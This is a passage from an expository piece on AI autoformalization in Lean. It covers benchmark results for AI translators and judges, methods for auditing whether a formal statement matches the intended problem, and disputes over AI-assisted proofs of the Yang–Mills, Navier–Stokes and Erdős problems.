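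*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, with 178 problems from postgraduate to research level. The AI system had to translate each problem into a formal statement and prove it. The benchmark checks each translation against a set of smaller theorems that together are equivalent to the intended one, rather than asking a language model to judge it. A translation passes if Lean can derive each of the smaller theorems from it, and can derive the translation from all of them together. This test agreed with experts on 98.8% of the outputs they examined. A panel of three language models did much worse on the same outputs, recognising only 9.3% of the correct translations.

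In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) collected about 52,000 items from 103 graduate textbooks. They tested mostly small or open models, and their judge was right on only 75% of a test set of theorem statements, so their results are weak evidence of what the best systems can do. In *ReForm*, experts checked the translations directly.

| Test set | System | Compiled | Judged faithful | Judge's reliability |
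|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 university statements, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | Matched people in 91.5% of sampled cases |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | GPT-5.2 alone; most rejections were unjustified |
| The same | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | GPT-5.2 alone; most rejections were unjustified |
| 178 advanced problems, Han and colleagues | Claude Code (Opus 4.8) with Numina-Lean-Agent | 61.8% | 11.2% | Matched experts on 98.8% of outputs from other set-ups |
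| Graduate textbooks, Patel and colleagues | ReForm 8B | 19.0% | 9.8% | 75% accurate |
| ProofNet, *ReForm* | ReForm | not given here | 65.6%; experts found 69.4% | Wrong about 14% of the time |

The two newest models did better than their scores of 83.3% suggest. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review the 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 had rejected. The review attributed only four of the rejections to translation errors. It attributed most of the others to mistakes by GPT-5.2, and some to textbook statements that were wrong or ambiguous. GPT-5.2 had, for example, given two practically identical translations scores of 10 and 2. For nine pairs of translations with different verdicts, Lean proved that the two statements were equivalent, so part of this finding doesn't depend on trusting any language model.

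A fixed judge becomes less useful as translators improve. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, f the chance that the judge rejects a faithful one, and m the chance that it accepts an unfaithful one. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of them, along with 70 of the 700 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them and 99 of the 990 faithful ones, so only 8% of its rejections are correct.

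These results don't give an overall error rate for the newest models. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, the review misses about one error in six, and Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training. Still, for university-level statements that use standard concepts, the best models now seem to make few mistakes.

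Research mathematics looks much harder to formalize faithfully. In the test by Han and colleagues, only about 18% of the outputs that compiled were faithful, even with a strong model. On ProofNet, the same kind of test found that the rates of compiling and being faithful differed by about two percentage points on average across 16 models. ProofNet's statements are shorter and usually have one conclusion. Reference solutions in the benchmark Han and colleagues used each need 4.5 additional definitions or lemmas on average, and every definition is another chance to get the meaning wrong.

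The errors also tended to make the theorem weaker, which is the dangerous direction. Of the best system's 110 outputs that compiled, 20 were equivalent to the intended theorem. For another 20, Lean could derive the output from the intended theorem but not the reverse, which usually means that the system had added an assumption or dropped a conclusion. For five, Lean could derive the intended theorem from the output but not the reverse. For the remaining 65, it could not derive either from the other. Han and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5, which would probably do better.

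### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, shows when unfaithful translations matter. *Nature* published the paper on its method in November 2025. AlphaProof learned to prove theorems in Lean by trial and error, much as DeepMind's earlier system AlphaZero had learned chess and Go. This training required far more Lean problems than people had written.

DeepMind trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate math problems into Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it turned about one million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into about 80 million Lean statements. That is an average of 80 per problem, so many of the statements must have been alternative versions of the same problem.

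AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement, and it trained on every proof or disproof that Lean verified. A statement did not have to match its source to be useful for training. If a translation accidentally left out a condition and became false, AlphaProof could disprove it, and a correct disproof is as useful for learning Lean as a correct proof. "There are many ways you can capitalize on approximate translations," Thomas Hubert, the lead author, said in the article *DeepMind’s latest*. A trivial statement would have wasted some computing time, but it couldn't have trained the system on a false theorem, because the kernel correctly checked each proof against the statement it received.

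While trying to solve a problem, the system also trained on variations of it. Those variations did not need to match any intended problem either, as long as the final proof was of the original problem.

For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the match did matter, and DeepMind did not use its automatic translator. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The announcement doesn't name the translators, but it credits nine people as Lean experts. Three of the problems that AlphaProof solved asked for an answer as well as a proof. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, confirmed that the team left the answer blank in the formal statement. The first problem looked roughly like this:

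```
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋} = _ := by
  sorry
```

The underscore is the blank that AlphaProof had to fill with a description of all the numbers α that have the stated property. It then had to prove that the description was right. The correct answer is the even integers. AlphaProof solved three problems, taking up to three days for some. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored the solutions.

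Later systems soon passed that level. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal performance on the 2025 Olympiad, and that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. DeepMind applied a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, to Erdős problems. Others began to translate whole papers. The start-up Math, Inc. wants to turn papers and books into Lean automatically, according to Scientific American, and contacted a group formalizing Maryna Viazovska's proofs.

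In a July 2024 discussion of AlphaProof's results, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard joked that he could offer AI developers another competition, since Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. He added that "everyone knows this is ridiculous". In November 2026, Alpöge announced the proof he had found with Claude.

Checking that a formal statement matches the intended problem has not sped up as much as producing and formalizing proofs. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote later that month that OpenAI's agents had needed 88 hours for the proof and another 17 to formalize and check it in Lean. Mathematicians were then still reviewing the 166-page report, partly to check that the Lean statement matched the mathematical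 claim.

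## Checking that a formal statement means what it should

In October 2026, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper does not match the Lean proof released with it (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*). Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but not in the way the paper describes. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

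A recipient should therefore compare the formal statement with the original problem rather than rely on the accompanying paper. As Pollack noted, this requires reading the statement and its definitions but not the proof. Lean can check much of the work. The safest text to audit is the recipient's own challenge file, since code in a submission can change how Lean displays a statement.

### Reading every definition

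The auditor looks up each name in the formal statement, then each name in those definitions, and continues until only familiar Mathlib terms are left. The auditor can skip the proofs of cited theorems, because they cannot change what the statement means, and this greatly shortens the list. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean project on Brownian motion whose main theorem depends on 227 items. A tool called Lean Compass selects the 14 that a person needs to review. The paper's benchmark contains 197 formal statements from 18 projects. A typical statement depends on about 10 items from its own project, but two depend on more than 4,700.

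For an important theorem, it can be worth auditing the statement and all its definitions down to Lean's primitives. The project team for *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* did this with an author of the original paper, after comparator had matched the main theorem with its target.

In Lean, `#print` followed by a name displays its definition, and `set_option pp.all true` displays the details that ordinary notation hides. Zhang and colleagues describe an error hidden this way in Claude Opus 5.5's translation of a formula for the number of different abelian groups with n elements. A comparison of two groups has to specify which multiplication each one uses, and Lean filled in the default multiplication on the numbers from 0 to n − 1 for both. Every group therefore looked the same and the count was always 1, although the correct count for n = 4 is 2. The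 source code looks reasonable, but the expanded version shows the wrong multiplication.

Reading can in principle catch any error, but people miss some. When three reviewers scored 59 translations for Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases. In another batch, most of the reviewers accepted a translation that had dropped the condition a ≤ b, although Lean confirms that the statement is false without it.

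Auditors should also read any notes on scope that come with the proof. Qiu and colleagues point to an OpenAI manuscript on hyperbolic groups that requires a certain complex to be two-dimensional. The Lean version omits this requirement, which OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation.

### Testing definitions on examples

A definition can be too strict and exclude objects it should cover, or too loose and include objects it shouldn't. The auditor can look for both faults by proving in Lean that the definition holds for a few known examples and fails for a few known non-examples.

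*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements of seven famous problems, had an error in its statement of whether P = NP until September 2026. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly with the help of a certificate. The collection encoded certificates in a way that put every problem in NP, including problems that no computer can solve. Testing the definition on a non-example, such as the halting problem, could have revealed the error.

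The collection's version of the Hodge conjecture, which is about certain geometric shapes defined by polynomial equations, had the opposite fault. Kevin Buzzard proved in Lean that no shape satisfying the collection's definition contained any complex points, so the formal conjecture was vacuously true. Testing the definition on a single point, the simplest example, would have revealed this. Fixing that fault alone would have made the statement false, because another part of the definition allowed an essential map to be zero.

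Examples can also expose hypotheses that are consistent but far too strong. In one of the projects that Qiu and colleagues studied, a theorem was about a sequence of random gains that average zero, such as winnings from a fair game. Each gain should become known after its round, but the formal definition required it to be known beforehand. If you already know what you will win, your expected winnings are that amount, and in a fair game they must be zero. The theorem therefore applied only to games in which nobody ever wins or loses anything. Checking the hypotheses for contradictions would not have revealed the error, because such games exist, but testing the definition on an ordinary coin-tossing game would have.

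The auditor can also check a definition by proving its standard consequences. For example, a definition of area should give a unit square an area of 1 and make the areas of two separate regions add up. If a standard theorem is false under the definition, or unexpectedly hard to prove, the definition is probably wrong.

A computer can run many such tests on formulas. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a project to translate a US government reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. Where possible, the project's software evaluates both sides of a formal equation at sample points and compares the results. This catches wrong signs and incompatible conventions. It tends to miss an equation with the wrong domain, because the two sides may agree at every sample point.

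The evidence for these tests comes mostly from individual cases, and a definition can pass every test and still be wrong in a case that nobody tried. The maintainers of the Millennium collection now ask anyone who changes a statement to include a test showing that the new version is not trivially provable or refutable.

### Looking for contradictions and easy proofs

An auditor can also use Lean, alone or with an AI system, to try to derive `False` from the hypotheses or prove the negation of the whole statement. Success shows that the hypotheses are contradictory or that the statement is false. For the textbook claim about matrices closed under products and inverses, Zhang and colleagues' two AI judges disagreed about the literal translation, as the human reviewers had. GPT-5.2 gave it 6 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 10. Lean can verify the zero-matrix counterexample, so the auditor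 can establish that the translation is false without relying on either judge.

A finished proof can be used to check for contradictory hypotheses. Mei and Douglas's software replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary proposition and tries to compile the same proof. If it still compiles, it would prove any conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. They added this check after a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, two functions used in optics, turned out to have contradictory hypotheses. One hypothesis required a list of the zeros to be complete, another specified its order, and no list could satisfy both. An AI system had translated the statement back into English, and another had judged it faithful. Nobody noticed the contradiction until someone reviewed the proof.

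A related test is to delete one hypothesis at a time and see whether the proof still compiles. If a supposedly essential condition turns out to be unnecessary, either the theorem is more general than people thought or the statement is wrong.

A statement can also be trivial because it joins alternatives with "or". "Either P = NP or P ≠ NP" follows from the law of excluded middle, so proving it doesn't show which is true. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. The Millennium collection keeps them separate because its maintainers found a proof, using no fluid dynamics, that at least one of the four holds.

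None of these searches can show that a statement is correct. Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that there isn't one, and many misformalizations are neither contradictory nor trivial.

### Comparing two independent versions

Another method is to have someone who has not seen the formal statement write a second one from the original problem, and then to prove in Lean that the two are equivalent.

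Any two true statements are logically equivalent, because a proof that one implies the other can ignore the first and simply prove the second. In this sense, Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to the statement that there are infinitely many primes. A proof of equivalence is therefore informative about meaning only if it uses each statement to derive the other, as BEq, the test that Zhang and colleagues used, requires. Comparing the definitions is often better, because a proof that exactly the same numbers are "perfect" under two definitions can't ignore either of them.

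Someone who already has a proof can use it to prove their own formal version of the theorem, as Rute suggested. They then don't need to check what the submitted version means, but their own version may still be wrong, and two authors can forget the same condition.

An auditor can't conclude much from a failure to prove two translations equivalent. Zhang and colleagues ran BEq on 183 pairs of translations that their AI judges had accepted, each including one that a human expert had confirmed. BEq proved 113 pairs equivalent, including all 46 that used essentially the same Lean encoding but only 67 of the 137 that used different ones. The other 70 pairs may well be equivalent too.

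### Translating back into prose, and AI judges

Back-translation means turning the formal statement into ordinary language and comparing the result with the original problem. Mei and Douglas first remove all comments from the Lean code so that the translator can't copy the intended meaning from them. One AI system then writes out the statement, its variables and its constraints in English, and a second compares this with the original problem. Separating the jobs makes it harder for a system to dismiss a discrepancy it has found. The method is good at finding missing conditions and changed quantifiers, but as the Fresnel case shows, an English sentence that sounds faithful can still contain a contradiction.

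A simpler approach is to show an AI judge the source and the formal version and ask whether they match. The judge described in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) copies out each condition and conclusion of the source, compares them one by one with the formal version, and looks for anything missing or added. It does this three times, and two negative verdicts are enough to reject the formal version.

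The table compares some recent results. "Combined checks" means Mei and Douglas's direct AI judge, back-translation, numerical tests and vacuity tests used together, with a single serious failure flagging the statement.

| Test | Method | Unfaithful statements missed | Faithful statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions, Mei and Douglas | GPT-5.5 as sole judge | 28 of 289 (10%) | 18% |
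| The same | Combined checks | 5 of 289 (2%) | 45% |
| Lean projects, Qiu and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol, short instructions | 21 of 110 (19%) | 14% |
| The same | GPT-6.1 Sol, structured comparison | 8 of 109 (7%) | 46% |

In both tests, the method that missed fewer errors also wrongly flagged nearly half of the faithful statements. That would be a serious problem for someone building a library of 100,000 theorems, but it matters little to someone auditing one famous result, who can investigate every flag. Even so, an AI judge that misses 7% of the errors should not make the final decision.

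These figures may overstate how well the methods work. Mei and Douglas designed their checks for the kind of formula they tested, although the combined checks also missed fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on ProofNet (14 versus 26). In Qiu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6 Astra proposed the answers that were treated as correct, and a person decided only the cases it was unsure about. If Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol misunderstand a statement in the same way, the benchmark counts the mistake as a correct answer, and this may be more likely because OpenAI made both models.

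Shared mistakes are a more general problem. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Much of this agreement is legitimate, since many of the translations were correct. But Zhang and colleagues warn that it is not independent confirmation, because different language models make correlated errors. As with two kernels, the value of a second judge depends on how often it catches errors the first has missed.

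An AI translator and an AI judge can share mistakes in the same way. If both assume that a familiar name has its usual meaning, the judge will approve the translator's error. AI judges can still be useful. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, GPT-5.2 translated statements and was also one of the two judges, and human reviewers confirmed nearly all the acceptances they checked. But when experts reviewed the items that Mei and Douglas's checks had flagged in Zhang and colleagues' data, they found 61 defects among those labelled correct. That count includes faults in the source texts as well as in the translations.

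A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Qiu and colleagues describe a theorem about a cryptographic protocol that should have used ordinary finite number systems, but the Lean version also allowed a system in which 1 + 1 = 1 and subtraction is impossible. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly rejected the statement but wrongly dismissed this difference and objected to something else. Astra reviewed 101 correct rejections by Sol and found that 92 gave reasons consistent with the reference explanation.

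AI judges also make basic logical mistakes. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) manually checked 50 difficult cases and found that Claude Opus 4.5 had missed six errors, including some in which one property had replaced another. The model also wrongly flagged wordings that were logically equivalent.

An AI judge is therefore most useful for producing specific objections that a person or Lean can check. Ideally, the human reviewer reads the statement before seeing the AI's verdict. The annotators for *Reasoning without Gold Standards* did not know what any automatic judge had decided or which system had written the translation.

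### One flawed statement, method by method

The false definition of a perfect number from the previous section makes a good test case, because its theorem has a valid proof:

```
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d = n

theorem no_odd_perfect : ∀ n, Odd n → 1 < n → ¬ IsPerfect n
```

The flaw, again, is that `n.divisors` includes n itself. The methods give the following results:

| Method | Result |
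|---|---|
| Read the definitions | Reveals the flaw if the reader looks up `divisors` |
| Test known examples | Reveals it, because 6 should be perfect and isn't |
| Prove known consequences | Reveals it, because Euclid's rule for constructing even perfect numbers fails |
| Derive a contradiction from the hypotheses | Finds nothing, because 3 is odd and greater than 1 |
| Prove the negation | Finds nothing, because the formal theorem is true |
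| Delete a hypothesis | Gives a strong warning, because the theorem is still provable without `Odd n` |
| Compare with Mathlib's own definition, `Nat.Perfect` | Reveals it, because the two disagree about 6 |
| Translate back into prose | Reveals it only if the translator writes "all divisors" and the judge notices |

The example test takes one line:

```
example : ¬ IsPerfect 6 := by unfold IsPerfect; decide
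```

Here `decide` tells Lean to settle the question by calculation. Since 6 is perfect, this proof should have been impossible.

Comparing whole theorems would have been much less helpful than comparing definitions. The correct theorem easily implies the misstated one, which is provable anyway. Proving the reverse implication in Lean would require solving the ancient problem, so a proof search would fail without revealing why.

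### Why some problems are much harder to audit

Someone auditing a statement about prime numbers can usually trust Mathlib's definitions, because many people have already read and used them. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is short and uses only standard Mathlib terms. If a problem needs new definitions, most of the statement's meaning depends on them, and their author may be the only person who has tested them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) contrasts the Riemann hypothesis, which has a statement in Lean, with quantum field theory, which did not yet have a definition there.

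The Millennium collection shows the same contrast. In September 2026 its maintainers withdrew two of its seven statements as valid targets. One was the Hodge conjecture, which needs concepts that Mathlib lacks. The other was about Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four known forces. The collection's definition did not properly connect the quantum theory with the Yang–Mills equations or with relativity, so a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy the existence statement. Until that month, the definition also contained a contradictory axiom, so nothing could satisfy it.

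An author can exploit this freedom without meaning to. In *New Member*, a July 2025 post on the Lean forum, Washburn (2025) presented 9,250 lines of Lean as a proof of the Yang–Mills problem with no `sorry` and no added axioms. The final theorem states that a suitable space, field and number exist and that the field satisfies a property called `is_pure_su3_ym`. The whole claim therefore depends on how Washburn defined the objects and that property, partly using his own framework, Recognition Science. Neither the kernel nor the axiom report checks whether those definitions describe Yang–Mills theory.

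### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions. "Pure" means that the theory includes the particles that carry a force but not the matter they act on. According to the announcement, quoted in the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the model had written a proof in ordinary prose by September 9, and OpenAI finished the Lean version on October 16.

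The official Millennium problem, as quoted in *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem* (Douglas, 2004), is to prove that for every symmetry group of a certain kind, quantum Yang–Mills theory on four-dimensional space exists and has a mass gap. A mass gap means that the theory's lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI's proof concerns only the existence part.

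Saying that a mathematical object "exists" usually needs no explanation once the object is defined, but there is no accepted definition of a quantum field theory, as Woit pointed out in *Formalization of QFT?* in March 2026. James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe describe one as a probability distribution over possible fields that obeys five axioms. Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader instead use a family of functions that describe how the field's values at different points are related, with similar but not identical axioms.

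A Lean project had recently shown that the free scalar field, a well-understood theory without interactions, satisfies Glimm and Jaffe's axioms. This is a useful test of the project's definition, but a definition can pass a test on a familiar example and still be unsuitable for the problem at hand. Woit argued that this one does not fit the fields that matter in fundamental physics, including those of Yang–Mills theory.

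The usual way to construct such a theory is to start with a finite grid of points instead of continuous space, because every quantity on a finite grid is an ordinary integral. One then shrinks the grid's spacing towards zero and lets its total size grow to infinity. The hard part is proving that the results approach a limit and that this limit has the right properties. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI's proof builds on work of this kind by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s.

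A compactness argument is a relatively weak way to get a limit. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … does not approach any single number, but keeping only every second term gives a sequence that does. Compactness guarantees that some selection of this kind works, but different selections may have different limits, and the argument may give little information about the limit it finds.

Anyone auditing a definition of "exists" for this problem should therefore find out:

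- whether the theory covers all of four-dimensional space or only a finite region
- what connects the limit with the Yang–Mills equations, so that an unrelated toy model can't satisfy the statement
- which axioms the theorem establishes for the limit (a square grid looks the same only after rotations by a right angle, for example, so symmetry under all rotations needs a separate proof)
- whether the statement excludes a theory with no interactions, since that is all one gets from a similar construction with simpler fields in four dimensions

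### What the committee checked

OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five outside physicists: David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe and Edward Witten had written the official description of the Millennium problem, and Douglas had written the 2004 status report and later co-wrote *Beyond LLM Judge*.

On November 10 the committee announced that it was satisfied. According to Mint, the physicists had checked that the Lean formalization, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem, and had concluded that the model had solved the existence part. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page prose proof. This was a sensible way to divide the work, because Lean had already checked the reasoning and the physicists could concentrate on what the theorem meant, which Lean could not check.

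The committee released the Lean code with its assessment but initially kept the prose proof private. Other people could still check the formal result, and within hours some were using AI agents to derive explanations from the code. But without the prose, it was harder to find out what ideas the proof contained. After considerable criticism, the committee released the 1,147-page prose proof in late November.

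Woit's most serious objection concerns the meaning of "exists". In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he cites a passage from the official problem description, Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. Under this description, a compactness argument does not count as a solution to the existence part unless further work shows that the limit behaves as it should, for example by satisfying the axioms and having a mass gap. Woit says that the passage excludes exactly the kind of result OpenAI has, so it is untrue to call that result half of a Millennium problem.

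He is right that the result leaves important questions open. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the paper accompanying the proof acknowledges that it does not establish a mass gap or show that the limit is unique as the region grows to infinity. But failing to prove a mass gap can't be enough to disqualify the result, because then nobody could solve the existence part on its own. The question is whether the theorem establishes enough of the axioms for the limit. Jaffe, who helped write the exclusion, was on the committee that accepted the proof, which counts in OpenAI's favour. Witten, the other author, called the proof a "very important milestone", which is weaker than saying that it meets the official conditions.

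Even if Woit's reading of the official problem is correct, the Lean proof is still valid for the statement it contains. The disagreement is about what that statement has to include, and anyone can examine the statement in the published code.

The committee's verdict of November 10 also covers less than OpenAI announced in October. The company claimed existence proofs for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force with matter included, and for what it called a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit describes the committee's later assessments of this material as "highly incomplete". He adds that the second theory has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model. If he is right, even a flawless Lean proof about that theory would not justify calling it a completion of the Standard Model.

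## From a proved statement to a solved problem: the Erdős problems

The dispute over Yang–Mills theory is about what one famous problem requires. Paul Erdős's problems raise the same issue on a smaller scale, and AI systems have attempted enough of them that one can measure how often a correct proof fails to solve the intended problem.

Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize for the answer. In 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting the questions on a website, which listed 1,221 of them by October 2026. Erdős sometimes worded them ambiguously, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

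Many of the problems also have a Lean statement in Formal Conjectures, the Google DeepMind library that supplied most of Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the library, counts 7,559 Lean statements, including 3,424 from Erdős's problems. Of those Erdős statements, 827 were open research questions. One problem can have several statements because contributors add solved cases, variants and simple tests.

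The problems suit AI systems for several reasons. Most are in number theory, combinatorics or graph theory, where language models do relatively well and Mathlib already has many of the definitions. They range from very easy to extremely hard, so even a weak system can solve a few. Bloom's website gave AI companies a single list to work through. And nobody had tried very hard to solve some of them. On the website, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and not found one, according to a definition quoted in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026).

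### When the original wording is wrong

Contributors to Formal Conjectures have corrected 291 misformalizations. In 252 of them, the source stated the problem correctly and the mistake was in the Lean translation. In the other 39, even a literal translation would have stated the wrong problem, because the source left out a condition that specialists would assume (23 cases) or was itself wrong (16 cases).

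Dropping two words made Problem 918 trivial. The problem is about colouring the points of an infinite network so that no two joined points have the same colour. Erdős and András Hajnal asked whether a certain kind of network could need a very large infinity of colours even though every part of a certain smaller infinite size needs *at most* countably many. Erdős dropped "at most" in a later paper, which required each such part to need infinitely many colours and made the answer trivially no. If countably many colours are enough for a part of that size, some colour covers as many points as the whole part has, and those points form a part of the same size that needs only one colour. AlphaProof and commenters on the website both found trivial solutions of this kind, and the library now has the original condition.

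### Problem 728, from the flawed wording to the proof

Problem 728 comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős and three co-authors. In its loose form, it asks whether, for positive constants ε and C, there are infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n that satisfy all of these conditions:

- a ≥ εn and b ≥ εn
- a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!
- a + b > n + C log n

Here a! means 1 × 2 × … × a. For example, a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6 satisfy the divisibility condition, because 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440. Erdős had shown that if a! b! divides n! itself, then a + b can exceed n by at most a constant times log n. The question is apparently whether the extra factor (a + b − n)! lets a + b exceed n by more.

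As worded, the problem is trivial. If a = n, then a + b − n = b, so the divisibility condition becomes

n! b! divides n! b!

and this is always true. When ε is at most 1, a = n also satisfies a ≥ εn. The remaining conditions only require b to be at least εn and more than C log n, so every sufficiently large b works. There is even a trivial answer for larger ε. Take n = 1 and b = a + 1. The divisibility condition then says that a! (a + 1)! divides (2a)!, which is true for every a, and log 1 is 0, so the last condition holds as well.

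The Lean statement in Formal Conjectures had the same flaw. The repaired version considers only small ε and adds an upper limit on the excess, with C' standing for any number greater than C:

```
a ! * b ! ∣ n ! * (a + b - n)! ∧
a + b > n + C * log n ∧ a + b < n + C' * log n
```

Now a = n would require b to be at least εn and less than C' log n. This is impossible once n is large, because log n grows much more slowly than n. The solutions with n = 1 fail too, since both limits on the excess are then 0.

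The repaired Lean version requires only one triple (a, b, n) for every choice of C and C', but this implies the infinitely many triples that the original requires. Any range from C to C' contains infinitely many smaller ranges that don't overlap, and each of these must contain a different triple.

The users of Bloom's forum decided which version was the real problem, as *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced a Lean proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had written the argument in prose, and Harmonic's Aristotle had turned it into Lean. The wording on the website was still vague, and the forum's consensus was that Barreto had solved only part of the problem. The next day, he asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the forum had now settled on. It could, and Aristotle finished the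 new formal proof on January 6.

The theorem is that for any 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2, there are infinitely many triples in which a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, the divisibility condition holds, and

C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n.

The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, where k is the excess. The condition then becomes that the binomial coefficient "m + k choose k" divides "2m choose m", which can be checked separately for each prime p. Ernst Kummer proved that the number of times p divides "2m choose m" is the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. Most values of m produce many carries. The argument can fail for a given m if there are unusually few, or if one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p. A counting argument shows that these bad cases can't include every number between M and 2M when M is large, so a suitable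 m exists.

Terence Tao described the problem as solved more or less autonomously by AI "in the spirit of the problem", as the website's community had reconstructed it. He needed that qualification because the kernel checked the proof of a statement that people had chosen. They had good reasons for their choice, but they couldn't ask Erdős what he had meant. Ben Green, who wrote a similar list of problems, is alive and can be asked. When a DeepMind system solved a version of his problem 57 for real-valued functions, Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones, and the system helped to settle that version as well.

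### Problem 124 and its two versions

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on the library's statement of problem 124, and it returned a complete Lean proof. The problem had been open for almost 30 years. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean forum, Kevin Buzzard said that before anyone got excited, they should check that the Lean statement captured what Erdős meant and that nobody had already solved the problem.

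Bloom replied that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem, and Aristotle had proved the easier one. Both are about writing whole numbers as sums of powers of certain bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, using each power of each base at most once. If 1 is subtracted from each base, the reciprocals of the results must add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, this gives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The harder version, from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three others, excludes small powers such as 3⁰ = 1. The easier version, from two problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997, allows them.

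Allowing 1 makes the problem a consequence of a known result, Brown's criterion. List all the powers in order, including one copy of 1 for each base:

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

By the criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list if no entry is more than 1 greater than the sum of all the entries before it. For example, 27 passes this test because the entries before it add up to 42. In general, the powers of a base d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The condition on the bases therefore guarantees that the entries smaller than x add up to at least x − 1, as the criterion requires. Without the 1s, the list starts at 3 and the argument fails at the first entry.

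Bloom compared the difficulty to that of a competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it before. He had not tried it himself when he added it to the website. He speculated that Erdős had the harder version in mind in 1997 but wrote it down incorrectly.

The library's statement had one more flaw, an unintended extra hypothesis. It did no harm, because Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

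### Answers that already existed

Problem 707 is about sets such as {0, 1, 3}, in which no difference between two members occurs twice. Erdős asked whether every finite set of this kind is contained in a "perfect" one, whose differences give every non-zero remainder exactly once for some modulus. The set {0, 1, 3} is itself perfect, with modulus 7. In 2025 Alexeev and Dustin Mixon published a counterexample, with a Lean proof that a language model had written. But as Feng and colleagues note, Marshall Hall had given a counterexample in passing in 1947, decades before Erdős asked the question. The Lean proof therefore did not settle an open question, though it is still useful because it removes any doubt about the answer.

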